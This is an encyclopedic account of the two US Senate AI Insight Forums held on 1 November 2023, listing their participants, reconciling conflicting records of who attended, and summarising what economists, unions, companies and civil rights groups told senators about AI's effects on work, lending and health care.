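# Participants in the Senate AI Insight Forums of 1 November 2023

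## How the two forums were arranged and who took part

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) that four United States senators held with outside experts between September and December 2023. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, hosted them with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, and by their count more than 150 experts took part in the series. They held two forums on Wednesday 1 November. The third forum, in the morning, dealt with the workforce and had fifteen outside participants. The fourth, in the afternoon, dealt with high-impact AI and had sixteen. High-impact AI means AI used in decisions that affect people's rights, safety or livelihood, such as those in lending, housing,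 hiring, medicine and policing.

### A closed meeting instead of a hearing

According to Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, a running record on the news site Tech Policy Press, Schumer announced the series in June 2023 and argued that committee hearings, the Senate's usual way of learning about a subject, were not sufficient for AI. By October he was making the more modest claim, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, that the forums supplemented the work of the committees, which had already held more than fifteen hearings on AI that year.

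One of those committees held a hearing on AI and work on 31 October, the day before the workforce forum. The printed record of that hearing, the U.S. Senate's *AI and the Future of Work* (2023), gives the room, the senators present, the opening statement word for word and a witness's written answers to a senator's later questions. No comparable record exists for the forum. The hosts invited every senator and relevant Senate staff, kept the press and public out, and released no transcript. According to the AI Working Group's May 2024 policy roadmap, they "acted as moderators" so that experts could challenge one another candidly. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had called closed sessions for technology companies a "terrible precedent" after the first forum, where the senators in the audience could not ask questions.

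After talking to participants in the fourth forum, Miller reported that the private format let people speak more freely than at a traditional hearing. But it also leaves outsiders with little to check the hosts' account against. In his *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023) for the workforce forum, Schumer said that "we can all agree" that AI posed a real and pressing risk to workers. The day before the forum, one participant, the think-tank president Robert Atkinson, had told Axios he would argue that major effects on employment were unlikely. Atkinson may have changed his mind, or Schumer may have overstated the agreement. The roadmap's short summaries of the two forums don't resolve this, because they attribute views to "some participants" or "many participants" without naming anyone.

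The fullest public evidence is the written statements that participants submitted and Schumer's office posted online. The statements show what each organisation wanted senators to read, which may differ from what its representative said. They are not records of speech, and two of those for 1 November are dated 27 and 30 October. Schumer's office nevertheless introduced the earlier batch, in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, as "the statements made at the forum".

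### The day and its setting

The workforce forum ran from 10:30 am to 12:30 pm and the high-impact forum from 3 to 5 pm, according to Axios' *Inside Schumer's workforce and high-impact AI forums* (2023). Each spent an hour on risks, then an hour on opportunities. In the morning, Schumer led the first hour with Young and the second with Rounds, according to his *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* (2023). In his *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* (2023) for the afternoon, he assigned the hour on risks to himself and Young and the hour on opportunities to Rounds and Heinrich.

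Sixteen participants shared two hours, an average of seven and a half minutes each if no senator spoke. Dominique Harrison, who wanted to say more about how banks' algorithms treat communities of color, told Miller that there "just wasn't enough time" to raise her hand again. Few senators heard the discussion. They had floor votes on a spending package that day, and the audience was mostly staff, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*. Jason Oxman, a participant, told the Examiner he estimated that about ten senators besides the four hosts came to the afternoon session at some point.

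On Monday 30 October, two days before the forums, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. It required companies developing the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government, and it directed the Department of Labor to write principles for employers that use AI. But an executive order relies on powers that Congress has already granted, and Schumer wanted a statute. "You can't solve this problem without legislation," he said, in remarks that Axios reported on Tuesday, the day he and his three co-hosts met Biden at the White House. On Wednesday, the day of the forums, the British government opened its two-day AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, had worried that the executive order would shape the afternoon's discussion,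 but she told Miller that "it did not at all", because the order was still very general and people in the room were talking about concrete things.

### The complaint about labour

Labour's share of the seats had already drawn complaints a week earlier. On 24 October, as the second forum began, a coalition of worker and civil society groups sent Schumer a letter asking him to put workers at the centre of the Senate's work on AI. One of the groups was Turkopticon, which organises people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, including tasks used to train AI. Turkopticon's *20+ Groups Tell Congress* lists 24 signatories and cites Axios's breakdown of the second forum's 21 guests: twelve industry executives, five academics, three members of civil society and one labour leader.

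The number of signatories is a little uncertain. TechEquity Collaborative's *To Sen. Schumer*, a post by another signatory, names three groups and "24 others". The coalition wanted Congress to attend to the pay and safety of the "data workers" who help build AI systems, strengthen the right to organise, restrain surveillance and automated management, and change policies that reward employers for replacing people. In the letter, which TechEquity Collaborative (2023) posted, the coalition also complained that leading AI companies had failed to answer questions from members of Congress about data workers' conditions.

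Schumer had already listed the workforce as a topic in June, so the letter was not the reason for holding a workforce forum. Axios reported that his office announced the two November forums in the same week as the letter, but it is not publicly known whether the complaint changed the guest list. Unions were much better represented on 1 November, at least in the morning.

### The participants

The tracker and the roadmap's appendix match on 30 of the 31 names. The positions listed below are those participants held in November 2023, as far as the records show.

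**Third forum: AI and the workforce**

| Name | Post on 1 November 2023 | Type of organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | Professor of economics, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | University |
| Robert D. Atkinson | Founder and president, Information Technology and Innovation Foundation | Think tank |
| Bonnie Castillo | Executive director, National Nurses United | Union |
| Arnab Chakraborty | Senior managing director of data and AI, Accenture | Company (consulting) |
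| Claude Cummings Jr. | President, Communications Workers of America | Union |
| Michael Fraccaro | Chief people officer, Mastercard | Company (payments) |
| Patrick Gaspard | President and CEO, Center for American Progress | Think tank |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | University |
| Chris Hyams | CEO, Indeed | Company (job listings) |
| Austin Keyser | Government affairs assistant to the international president, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers | Union |
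| Allyson Knox | Senior director of education policy, Microsoft | Company (software) |
| Anton Korinek | Professor of economics, University of Virginia | University |
| Rachel Lyons | Legislative director, United Food and Commercial Workers | Union |
| Paul Schwalb | Executive secretary-treasurer, UNITE HERE Local 25 | Union (hospitality) |
| Michael R. Strain | Director of economic policy studies, American Enterprise Institute | Think tank |

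**Fourth forum: high-impact uses of AI**

| Name | Post on 1 November 2023 | Type of organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Yvette Badu-Nimako | Vice president of policy, National Urban League | Civil rights group |
| Tulsee Doshi | Director and head of product for responsible AI, Google | Company (technology) |
| Dave Girouard | Founder and CEO, Upstart | Company (online lending) |
| Seth Hain | Senior vice president of research and development, Epic | Company (health records) |
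| Dominique Harrison | Director of technology policy, Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies (uncertain) | Policy group |
| Surya Mattu | Co-founder and lead, Digital Witness Lab, Princeton University | University |
| Margaret Mitchell | Researcher and chief ethics scientist, Hugging Face | Company (AI model sharing) |
| Arvind Narayanan | Professor of computer science, Princeton University | University |
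| Prem Natarajan | Chief scientist and head of enterprise data and AI, Capital One | Company (banking) |
| Cathy O'Neil | Founder and CEO, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing | Audit firm |
| Jason Oxman | President and CEO, Information Technology Industry Council | Trade association |
| Lisa Rice | President and CEO, National Fair Housing Alliance | Housing and civil rights group |
| Julia Stoyanovich | Co-founder and director, Center for Responsible AI, New York University | University |
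| Hoan Ton-That | Co-founder and CEO, Clearview AI | Company (facial recognition) |
| Reggie Townsend | Vice president of data ethics, SAS Institute | Company (analytics software) |
| Alvin Velazquez (probably) or Janelle Jones | Associate general counsel, or national policy director, Service Employees International Union | Union |

O'Neil's firm carries out algorithmic audits, structured tests of whether an automated system works and whom it harms. If her firm and Oxman's trade association are counted with the companies, business had 13 of the day's 31 seats, a smaller share than its 12 of 21 at the second forum. Unions had six seats, universities had six, and the remaining six went to three think tanks and three civil rights, housing or policy groups. Labour was represented mostly in the morning, when five of the six unions took part. The afternoon forum had one union and seven companies,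 several of which sell or use the systems under discussion.

Miller gave a different breakdown of the afternoon: seven from industry, three from academia, two from civil society and two consultants, for a total of fourteen. These numbers fit if she counted O'Neil and Harrison as the consultants and left out Oxman and the union, but this is a guess, so the names are more reliable than the categories.

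Schumer told the afternoon participants he was proud of the balance in the room. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2023) objected that day to the inclusion of Ton-That, whose company Clearview AI has faced bans and lawsuits in several countries over its facial recognition system. Evan Greer, the group's director, compared the invitation to asking an arsonist to a fire safety meeting. Neither Schumer nor Clearview answered the Washington Examiner's questions about it. Several people in the room told Miller that Ton-That got a notable amount of speaking time, partly because facial recognition was a large topic and partly because the format was loose.

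### Where the records conflict

The lists name different representatives for two unions. For the Communications Workers of America (CWA), Axios's advance list, published the day before the forum, named Ameenah Salaam, the union's secretary-treasurer, while the tracker and the appendix both name Claude Cummings, its president. The later lists are right, since the CWA reported the day after the forum that Cummings had spoken there and published a photograph whose caption places him there with Schumer.

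The late change also seems to explain why the appendix links to fourteen written statements for the fifteen morning participants and none for Cummings. The union did submit a statement, *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, in which Salaam set out its position under her own name. It is on Schumer's website. The three requests that the union reported Cummings making in person (a ban on abusive surveillance, protection of workers' privacy, and a right of appeal to a human) also appear in the statement, so it is fair to treat it as the union's case, though not as a record of his words.

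Sources disagree about who represented the Service Employees International Union. Axios, beforehand, and Miller, afterwards, both named Janelle Jones. The AI Working Group instead named Alvin Velazquez, a lawyer for the union, and linked to a statement filed under his name. But the linked document, a letter from the Service Employees International Union (2023) dated 27 October, is signed by Jones and does not mention Velazquez. His CV, however, suggests that he took part. It lists testimony to a bipartisan Senate forum on AI on 6 November 2023, although no forum was held that day. The nearest were on 1 and 8 November, and neither he nor the union is on the lists for the 8th.

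Most likely, Jones wrote, or at least signed, the letter and was due to speak, and Velazquez went in her place. The hosts' own list and his CV are together stronger evidence than an advance list and a tracker that may have relied on one. Miller recorded that "a labor leader" answered Ton-That by pointing out that facial recognition had also been used to surveil workers and unmask protesters. Only one union took part that afternoon, so the speaker was presumably its representative, either Jones or Velazquez.

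The appendix is a better guide than the other sources to participants' names but a worse one to the posts they held at the time, because the hosts compiled it for the May 2024 roadmap and updated some titles. It lists Alex Stamos of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a guest at the fifth forum, as its "former" director. It lists Harrison as a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, but in 2023 Axios and the tracker's list both placed her at the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies. The tracker's text called her a racial equity consultant and co-chair of a Brookings project that had not yet started. She may already have left the Joint Center by 1 November, but the available records are inconclusive.

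Other errors in the appendix are easier to correct. It lists Keyser as "International President for Government Affairs", but Keyser (2023), in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum*, gave his post as assistant to the international president. It also omits the local branch from Schwalb's title, which makes an officer of the Washington, DC, local look like a national one. All sixteen afternoon participants have a linked statement, counting the letter filed under Velazquez's name.

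## What the workforce participants told the Senate

Schumer opened the workforce forum by comparing AI with globalisation, which he said may have increased wealth but had eliminated millions of jobs while Congress was far too slow to help. Two of the economists he had invited, Daron Acemoglu (2023), in *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum*, and Michael Strain (2023), wrote that machines and software had changed American work more than trade had. Acemoglu associated this change with four decades of widening inequality, which he thought AI would probably make worse, while Strain thought the change had been disruptive but had, on the whole, moved households up the income scale.

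### Acemoglu on the direction of technology

Acemoglu estimated that automation explained about 50 to 70 percent of the increase in wage inequality between demographic groups in the United States. By automation he meant machines and algorithms taking over tasks that workers used to do. Most of his evidence came from industrial robots and older software, as he acknowledged. For AI he had less to go on, mainly a finding that in the late 2010s the workplaces with the most tasks AI could automate were the first to adopt it, and that they cut back on hiring at the same time. (His text bears the date 2 November, and so does MIT's page for it, *Written Comments for US Senate AI Insight Workforce Forum*, but the forum took place on the 1st.)

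Acemoglu's alternative was "pro-worker AI", which makes workers more capable instead of replacing or monitoring them. For example, an electrician facing a rare fault could use a system that finds similar cases and recommends what to try. He thought generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, suited this purpose well because it can pick out the information that matters in a given situation.

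Acemoglu gave three reasons why most companies had not built such tools, even if they are feasible and good for productivity. Competition and short-term performance targets push firms to cut costs, the largest technology companies make their money from automation tools and digital advertising, and the industry measures progress by how closely machines match people. He also argued that automating well-paid office work would not narrow inequality, because displaced accountants and financial analysts would compete with less-skilled workers for other jobs. He did not expect an enormous productivity boom either, because he thought AI could automate only some of the tasks people perform, and people already did many of those well.

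He suggested four policies:

- The government would fund research on AI that complements workers, perhaps through a new agency modelled on the National Institutes of Health.
- Congress would even out taxes on labour and capital. By his figures, firms and workers together pay 25 to 30 percent on labour, against about 5 percent on equipment and computers.
- A law would clarify who owns data, so that companies have a reason to invest in good data instead of taking whatever is free.
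- The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, would limit surveillance at work.

These would change what is profitable without forbidding companies to automate. They assume that people will still have useful work for AI to complement.

### Korinek's three scenarios

Anton Korinek (2023), in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, did not think Congress could rely on that assumption. He wrote that the computing power used to train leading AI systems had been quadrupling every year, and that better algorithms brought the effective growth to about tenfold a year. Because nobody knew what abilities would result, he asked senators to plan for three possibilities.

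In Korinek's first scenario, AI automates some tasks and creates new work, as the steam engine and electricity did. In the second, which he called the baseline, AI reaches human-level ability across all work tasks in 20 years. In the third, machines can do all cognitive work within five years, and white-collar jobs disappear faster than blue-collar ones because robotics has to catch up. The second and third scenarios both involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match all human cognitive abilities. Korinek gave each scenario a probability of at least 10 percent and said he was highly uncertain. These minimums are a weak forecast because they leave up to 70 percent unassigned, but they imply at least a 20 percent chance of AGI within 20 years, which is high enough to justify preparation.

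Korinek argued that if an AI system can do everything a cognitive worker does for less money, employers have no reason to pay the worker more than the system costs to run. Market wages for that work would then fall towards the running cost. If AI and advanced robots can together do nearly all jobs, wages in general would fall in the same way. He allowed for some exceptions, since customers may prefer a human for certain services and society may reserve certain jobs for people, but he doubted that these would create enough demand to hold wages up.

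Korinek agreed that the economy has always produced new jobs to replace the old ones, but he did not accept the usual objection that it will therefore keep doing so. New jobs, he argued, are new combinations of abilities that people already have, so a machine with all those abilities could do the new jobs too. This is a good answer if machines acquire all those abilities cheaply. It doesn't apply to his first scenario, where they don't.

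He expected that without reform, AGI would bring mass impoverishment even as it made the economy far more productive. He thought a full universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work, would still be a mistake in 2023 because existing programmes targeted help better at a lower cost. He instead proposed a "seed UBI", which would pay only a nominal amount but set up a payment system that could scale up automatically if work stopped providing most people's income.

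He also made two requests for the near term. A commission of AI experts and economists would test how well the safety net would protect people in each scenario, and work out how to raise taxes if labour's role shrank. The Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services would have 12 months to write an operational plan for changing the safety net and the tax code. The plan would cover who qualifies for benefits, how the money reaches them, where it comes from and how benefits adjust to the pace of automation.

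### Gaspard on spreading the work

Patrick Gaspard (2023), in *Patrick Gaspard's Statement for the Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, shared Korinek's sense of urgency but wanted to protect employment itself. He cited a Goldman Sachs projection that AI automation could affect 300 million full-time jobs worldwide. He also compared a McKinsey projection that generative AI and other automation could take over 30 percent of hours worked by 2030 with the Great Depression, when about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. The comparison is loose, because automating 30 percent of hours does not put 30 percent of people out of work if they move on to other tasks. Gaspard focused mainly on the response to the Depression, particularly the 1938 law that created the minimum wage and the 40-hour week, partly to share the available work among more people.

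He proposed five sets of tools:

1. Shorter average hours, through paid leave, wider overtime protection or a four-day week. The overtime salary threshold protected 63 percent of full-time salaried workers in 1975 and fewer than 15 percent in 2023.
2. Rules or incentives against layoffs, such as worksharing, in which an employer cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some people, and unemployment insurance replaces part of the lost pay. Only about half the states had active schemes.
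3. A federal job guarantee for the hardest-hit regions.
4. More generous unemployment insurance, open to contractors and long enough to allow retraining.
5. Changes to the tax system, so that companies profiting from the technology pay their share.

Gaspard thought these far better than relying on a UBI, which can't provide the dignity of a good job or the prospect of rising pay. He also feared that politicians would use a UBI as an excuse to abolish programmes that millions of families depend on. These objections apply only partly to Korinek's proposal, since he too opposed a large UBI under existing conditions. But his commission would reconsider Medicaid, food assistance and Social Security, and Gaspard's fear about cuts would apply there. Sharing out the work, as Gaspard proposed, helps only while there is enough work that employers will pay people to do, and Korinek's AGI scenarios put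 that in doubt.

### The case from economic history

Strain, of the American Enterprise Institute, considered fears of technological unemployment overblown. He argued that when technology lets a worker produce more in an hour, firms compete harder for that worker and wages rise. People with higher wages buy more, so businesses need more workers. The personal computer, the internet, the smartphone and industrial robots had all spread over the previous five decades, and the unemployment rate showed no upward trend. This is some evidence against the idea that each wave of technology leaves more people looking for work they can't find, though the rate leaves out people who have stopped looking.

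Strain expected the change to cause some pain. Around 1970, jobs were divided fairly evenly among low-, middle- and high-wage occupations, but by the mid-2010s only about a quarter were in the middle. He pointed to a "new middle" of growing occupations, such as heating mechanics, computer support specialists and paralegals, which need somewhat more education and social skill. He gave the senators principles rather than specific programmes, saying that policy should encourage work and ease the disruption without denying people the benefits of the technology.

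Robert Atkinson (2023), in *AI and the Workforce*, told Congress not to limit its support to AI that complements workers. If an insurer automates its claims processing and cuts a tenth of its staff, he wrote, those workers may suffer but millions of customers pay slightly lower premiums. He wanted faster adoption of AI, together with better unemployment insurance, retraining and job-search services. In 2015 the United States ranked 33rd of 34 countries for spending on such programmes as a share of the economy. He also wanted schools to make room for statistics, which 7.7 percent of high school students passed, while 87 percent passed geometry.

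### Atkinson's replies to the room

After the forum, Atkinson's think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, published his *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With*, a list of claims he had heard there and rejected. The list is rare evidence of what people said at the closed forum, but it paraphrases claims Atkinson opposed and names no speakers, so any match with the written statements is an inference.

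Atkinson disputed the claim that automation lowers wages because labour will end up priced below capital. He said that labour markets set wages, not employers, and that if he halved his analysts' pay, they would leave for other think tanks. This seems to be a reply to Korinek, and if so it misses his point, which was also about markets. The analysts could leave because other think tanks need analysts, but in Korinek's AGI scenarios, those think tanks could use the same cheap software instead of hiring them.

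Atkinson argued more convincingly against the claim that technology caused inequality. He noted that inequality fell in the 1950s and 1960s, when productivity growth from automation was at its peak, and rose after 1980, when productivity growth was less than half as fast. Acemoglu wrote that new tasks, worker training and tools that complemented people had supported wages in the earlier period, so the history fits both accounts. Atkinson's other example, the $26 billion that 25 hedge fund managers earned in 2021, concerns incomes at the very top, whereas Acemoglu's estimate was about wage gaps between demographic groups.

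Atkinson and Acemoglu were measuring different things when they discussed taxes. Atkinson's objection was about the timing of deductions, because companies can deduct wages and training costs at once but must spread deductions for machinery over years. Acemoglu's figure of 25 to 30 percent covered the taxes that firms and workers jointly pay on labour, and he named lowering payroll taxes as one way to reduce it. Deducting wages immediately does not remove those taxes. Gaspard also wrote that the tax system favoured capital, but he cited a paper Acemoglu had co-written, so his agreement adds no independent evidence.

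Someone had also warned of unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression. Atkinson replied that bad fiscal and monetary policy had caused the long unemployment of the 1930s, and that nearly every study of productivity growth from technology had found no increase in unemployment. He was probably answering Gaspard, who had already conceded in writing that the Depression had different causes. The studies are the stronger part of the reply, and the forum's central disagreement was over how much they prove. They are good evidence about technologies that replaced some human abilities and left others in demand, but they can't show what would happen if a technology replaced nearly all human abilities.

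Atkinson's weakest answer was on AGI. He responded to the suggestion that it could arrive in five years by quoting the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compared such expectations to seeing better car engines and concluding that warp drives were close. Brooks wrote that in 2015, years before ChatGPT. Korinek had put the chance at 10 percent or more, and an analogy does not show that it was lower. Atkinson gave more evidence in his written statement, where he listed work that AI could not do, from laying carpet and fighting fires to teaching children and legislating. But that list described the systems of 2023, and Korinek's argument was about how quickly they were changing.

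Atkinson and Acemoglu agreed that recent productivity growth had been poor. Atkinson blamed too little investment in automation, while Acemoglu suspected that firms had automated without making their workers more productive.

### What the unions asked for

Atkinson also reported that he and other speakers agreed that workers needed more help with job loss and that employers got better results from AI when they consulted staff. But after hearing the union representatives, he worried that organised labour would oppose any use of AI that eliminated jobs, a concern that their statements only partly support.

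UNITE HERE (2023), the hospitality union that Paul Schwalb represented, wrote that it did not automatically oppose new technology. Contracts covering more than half its members required employers to negotiate over technology, and the union had done so at more than a hundred worksites. Its main example was software that assigns rooms to hotel housekeepers. The union asked more than a hundred housekeepers to record their assignments. One had 11 rooms on two floors, and the program sent her back and forth between the floors four times with a cart that can weigh several hundred pounds. Other schedules put the rooms of departing guests, which take the most scrubbing and linen changing, at the start of the day. An experienced housekeeper would alternate them with lighter rooms. These cases show how a system that looks efficient can cause injuries, but the union chose them, so they don't show how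 often such schedules occur. The union wanted such programs to suggest an order that workers could override. It also wanted the government to certify software used in hiring, evaluation and dismissal, and a person to make the final decision.

Salaam presented a Communications Workers of America survey of nearly 3,000 of the union's call-centre members, carried out with Cornell and McMaster universities. Most said that automated feedback on their calls made their stress worse. Respondents also reported that tools for finding product and customer information improved their job satisfaction. The findings are self-reported and cover only union members, but the contrast fits Acemoglu's distinction between AI that assists people and AI that monitors them. Salaam wanted the law to make AI a mandatory subject of bargaining. Miller reported an emailed statement in which Claude Cummings called collective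 bargaining an essential safeguard, alongside his requests on surveillance, privacy and appeal to a human.

Bonnie Castillo (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, made the most restrictive demands. She argued that hospitals and developers should have to prove that a system is safe and effective for a specific group of patients before using it on them. She cited an outside evaluation which found that a widely used warning system for sepsis, a deadly complication of infection, missed more than 67 percent of cases. At one Michigan hospital, she said, an AI system for patient transfers failed to pass on that patients had Covid or weak immune systems, which needlessly exposed nurses and put vulnerable patients on Covid or flu units. Castillo wanted nurses to have a legal right to override AI and to bargain over whether an employer adopts it, not just over its effects. She also wanted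 a ban on using data from AI surveillance to discipline staff. Her position comes closest to the resistance Atkinson feared, though her argument rests on patient safety as well as on jobs. That argument is stronger for medical systems, where errors can kill, than for all workplace software.

Rachel Lyons wrote *Statement of Rachel Lyons* (2023) on behalf of the food and commercial workers' union, which has 1.2 million members. She asked for predictable schedules and a minimum number of staff for each group of self-checkout machines. She reported that a centralised payroll system the supermarket chain Kroger introduced in 2022 had left one worker unpaid for more than three months, and that store managers could no longer correct such mistakes themselves. She also raised more radical ideas, asking whether Congress should tax AI that destroys jobs, set a minimum number of jobs per employer, or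 make companies keep paying payroll tax for each job they replace. The payroll tax idea would address the same imbalance that Acemoglu wanted to correct, but by making automation more expensive instead of labour cheaper.

Keyser, of the electrical workers' union, was the most optimistic of the five. He said machines might take over routine tasks such as bending conduit in the coming decades, but AI needs data centres and a lot of electricity, and his members build and maintain the data centres and the grid. He counted 1,778 planned grid projects worth $113.4 billion. He still wanted stronger bargaining laws, so that unions could negotiate limits on intrusive monitoring and automated decisions.

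### What the employers said about skills and hiring

The employers talked mostly about training and about uses of AI that help staff. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Allyson Knox (2023) set out Microsoft's proposals: more apprenticeships, help for small businesses to train staff, and the extension of Pell grants, the federal grants that help students pay for college, to short courses in AI and other skills in demand. She cited a LinkedIn survey in which 44 percent of executives planned to use more AI in the next year and only 4 percent planned to reassess roles and cut staff because of it. That is reassuring only about the next year. Her figures for Microsoft and LinkedIn's free AI certificate suggest the limits of voluntary online courses. Since June, more than 220,000 people in the United States had used the material, and just over 7,000, or about 3 percent, had finished and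 passed the exam, although some of the others may still have been studying.

Michael Fraccaro described how Mastercard uses AI to match employees to internal opportunities, according to the HR Policy Association, an employers' group to which Mastercard, Accenture and Microsoft belong. Arnab Chakraborty of Accenture explained how AI could write up and standardise reports of customer calls. The Communications Workers' members do this sort of work, and the union's survey suggests that their reaction would depend on whether the software also graded them. Chris Hyams's *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) acknowledged both promise and risks for workers and offered the job site Indeed's help in writing AI rules. Neither Miller nor the HR Policy Association reported what José-Marie Griffiths, the president of Dakota State University, contributed.

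The association also noticed that the senators were more interested in opportunities than in job losses. After the meeting, Senator Rounds suggested that AI could reduce burnout and give nurses more time with patients, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Must Have Voice in AI, Schumer Says* (2023). Castillo, however, had told the senators that hospitals used AI to make nurses work faster and take on more patients than was safe.

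### Schumer's three takeaways

In his closing remarks, Schumer drew three lessons. The first was that government must create guardrails to prevent job displacement and protect workers' rights. Protecting workers' rights had broad support in the statements. All five unions, Gaspard and Acemoglu wanted limits on surveillance or automated management, and Korinek thought such rules vital even if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. There was much less agreement about preventing displacement. Atkinson opposed trying to prevent it, Strain wanted only to smooth it, and Korinek's main proposals were for supporting people after it happened. According to the HR Policy Association, Schumer acknowledged during the discussion a need for something like trade adjustment assistance, the federal aid for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Gaspard had criticised that programme in his statement for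 reaching too few people with too little money and poor training.

Schumer's second lesson was that the country needed robust federal investment in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) education and training. Nearly everyone supported some form of training, though not always in STEM. Atkinson and Knox favoured computer science and AI skills, whereas the unions asked for apprenticeships and for basic digital training at centres they run jointly with employers. Korinek thought that AI might make trade skills more valuable relative to cognitive ones. The $32 billion that Schumer mentioned for AI innovation included STEM funds that Congress had already authorised.

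Schumer's third lesson, support for STEM immigration, has the least basis in the written statements. None of the five economists and think-tank leaders asked for it in writing, and neither did the unions or Microsoft. Keyser wanted governments and industry to develop the skills of local workers "as a first resort". Another participant may have raised immigration at the forum, and Schumer added that immigrants must have the same workplace rights as American-born workers. He also said that workers should be "front and center" in developing and deploying AI, but his three lessons did not include the unions' more specific request for stronger rights to organise and bargain.

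## What the participants on high-impact AI told the Senate

After a forum on the future of work, the afternoon forum covered decisions that banks, hospitals, employers and the police were already making with AI. In his opening remarks, Schumer set aside "doomsday scenarios" and spoke of the "real pain" that existing systems were causing through loan denials and credit scores based on biased data, medical data that left some groups out, and facial recognition biased by skin tone and gender. Judging by the earlier forums, he said, everyone agreed on the need for federal guardrails against bias.

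### Credit and housing

Dave Girouard's company, Upstart, supplies AI lending models to about 100 banks and credit unions. In *Written Statement of Dave Girouard* (2023), he wrote that only about half of Americans had credit scores good enough for a bank-quality loan, although more than 80 percent had never defaulted. He concluded that conventional scoring was "bad math". The comparison slightly favors his argument, since those who had never defaulted may include people who had never borrowed. By his figures, Upstart's model approved 43 percent more Black borrowers than a model using credit scores alone, at annual interest rates 24 percent lower. The company tested every applicant and loan for bias and gave the results to its lending partners, and to regulators when they asked.

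Lisa Rice, of the National Fair Housing Alliance, was more worried about the data. In the 1930s the federal Home Owners' Loan Corporation drew maps that marked communities of color in red as "hazardous", partly because of who lived there. The Federal Housing Administration later used the maps to decide which mortgages to insure. Rice (2023) argued in *Written Statement of Ms. Lisa Rice* that the resulting segregation and unequal access to credit still shape the data behind credit scoring, insurance pricing and tenant screening. She said that discriminatory automated mortgage pricing costs Black and Latino borrowers an extra $765 million a year.

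Harrison (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, explained how this can happen without intent to discriminate. Lenders may use proxy variables, which are not about race but are closely associated with it. The result is disparate impact, in which a rule that is neutral on its face harms one protected group more than others. (Her statement doesn't mention the Joint Center, which suggests that she had already left it.)

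In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans, and the lender doesn't know who belongs to which group. Because of past segregation, 200 of the A applicants and 600 of the B applicants live in neighbourhoods that the lender's model rates as risky. The model approves 20 percent of applicants from those neighbourhoods and 45 percent of those from elsewhere.

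| Illustration: loans approved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods rated risky | 40 of 200 | 120 of 600 |
| Other neighbourhoods | 360 of 800 | 180 of 400 |
| All applicants | 400 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |

The model treats the two groups identically within each kind of neighbourhood, but overall it approves 40 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. If people in both kinds of neighbourhood repay equally often, the lender is also losing good customers. If they don't, the lender has a business reason for its rule, and the remaining question is whether another model could predict repayment as well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

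In the same example, if a better model approved 43 percent more people from each group, it would approve 572 from A and 429 from B. Many more people in group B would get loans, but their approval rate would still be three quarters of group A's. Girouard also wrote that Upstart's partners could approve at least 40 percent more borrowers overall than with traditional methods. His two figures have different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but the gain for Black borrowers may have been close to the gain for everyone. His figures are good evidence about wider access to credit, but much weaker evidence about the gap between groups.

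Harrison saw a similar trade-off in "alternative data", information that credit reports don't usually include. It can help people whose credit history is too thin for a score, but it can also make discrimination worse if the new variables correlate more closely with race or gender than the old ones. She wanted the United States to explore the European Union's approach, with standards for data quality, accuracy, non-discrimination and human oversight in all high-risk systems. Agencies could write and enforce rules, and people could seek redress. Rice asked for a comprehensive law, discrimination testing at every stage of a system's life, public access to key data, and a review by Congress's audit office of how federal agencies oversee AI bias.

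Prem Natarajan of Capital One thought banks already had most of what they needed. In his *AI Insight Forum Remarks* (2023), he pointed to the company's fair-lending reviews and to model risk management, the procedures banks use to validate and monitor their models. He gave no figures for approvals, prices or the results of bias tests, so his statement does not show how well these safeguards work.

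### Health care

Epic, which sells electronic health records, was using generative AI mainly to save clinicians time. Hain (2023), in *AI Insight Forum Written Statement for Seth Hain*, described a feature that drafts replies to patients' messages. The volume of these messages had risen during the pandemic to 157 percent of its earlier average. The clinician must choose either to edit the draft or to start with a blank reply. Other features summarise records or turn a recorded visit into a draft note. At least one of these generative tools was in use at 64 health systems. Hain wrote that AI drafts had been shown to include empathetic statements, but the study he cited compared answers to questions on a public social media forum, not replies clinicians had sent through Epic.

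He saw little risk that AI would displace health workers, because they were already in short supply. His case for safety rested on keeping a clinician "in the loop", which works only if the clinician checks the software's output. Narayanan (2023), in *The urgent need for accountability in predictive AI*, gave an example of people failing to check. Toronto adopted an AI tool to predict when a public beach was safe for swimming. Its makers did not intend anyone to rely on it alone, but city officials never questioned its recommendations, and the water was unsafe on most of the days when they declared it safe.

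Julia Stoyanovich gave radiology as a hopeful example. She thought AI and human experts together could make diagnoses more accurate. In *Statement of Julia Stoyanovich*, Stoyanovich (2023) said this would require more research, validation of the systems, training so that radiologists stay in control, and discussion with patients and their families. She thought it would be "irresponsible not to try", but she was describing a possibility and gave no results from a hospital.

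### Civil rights and work

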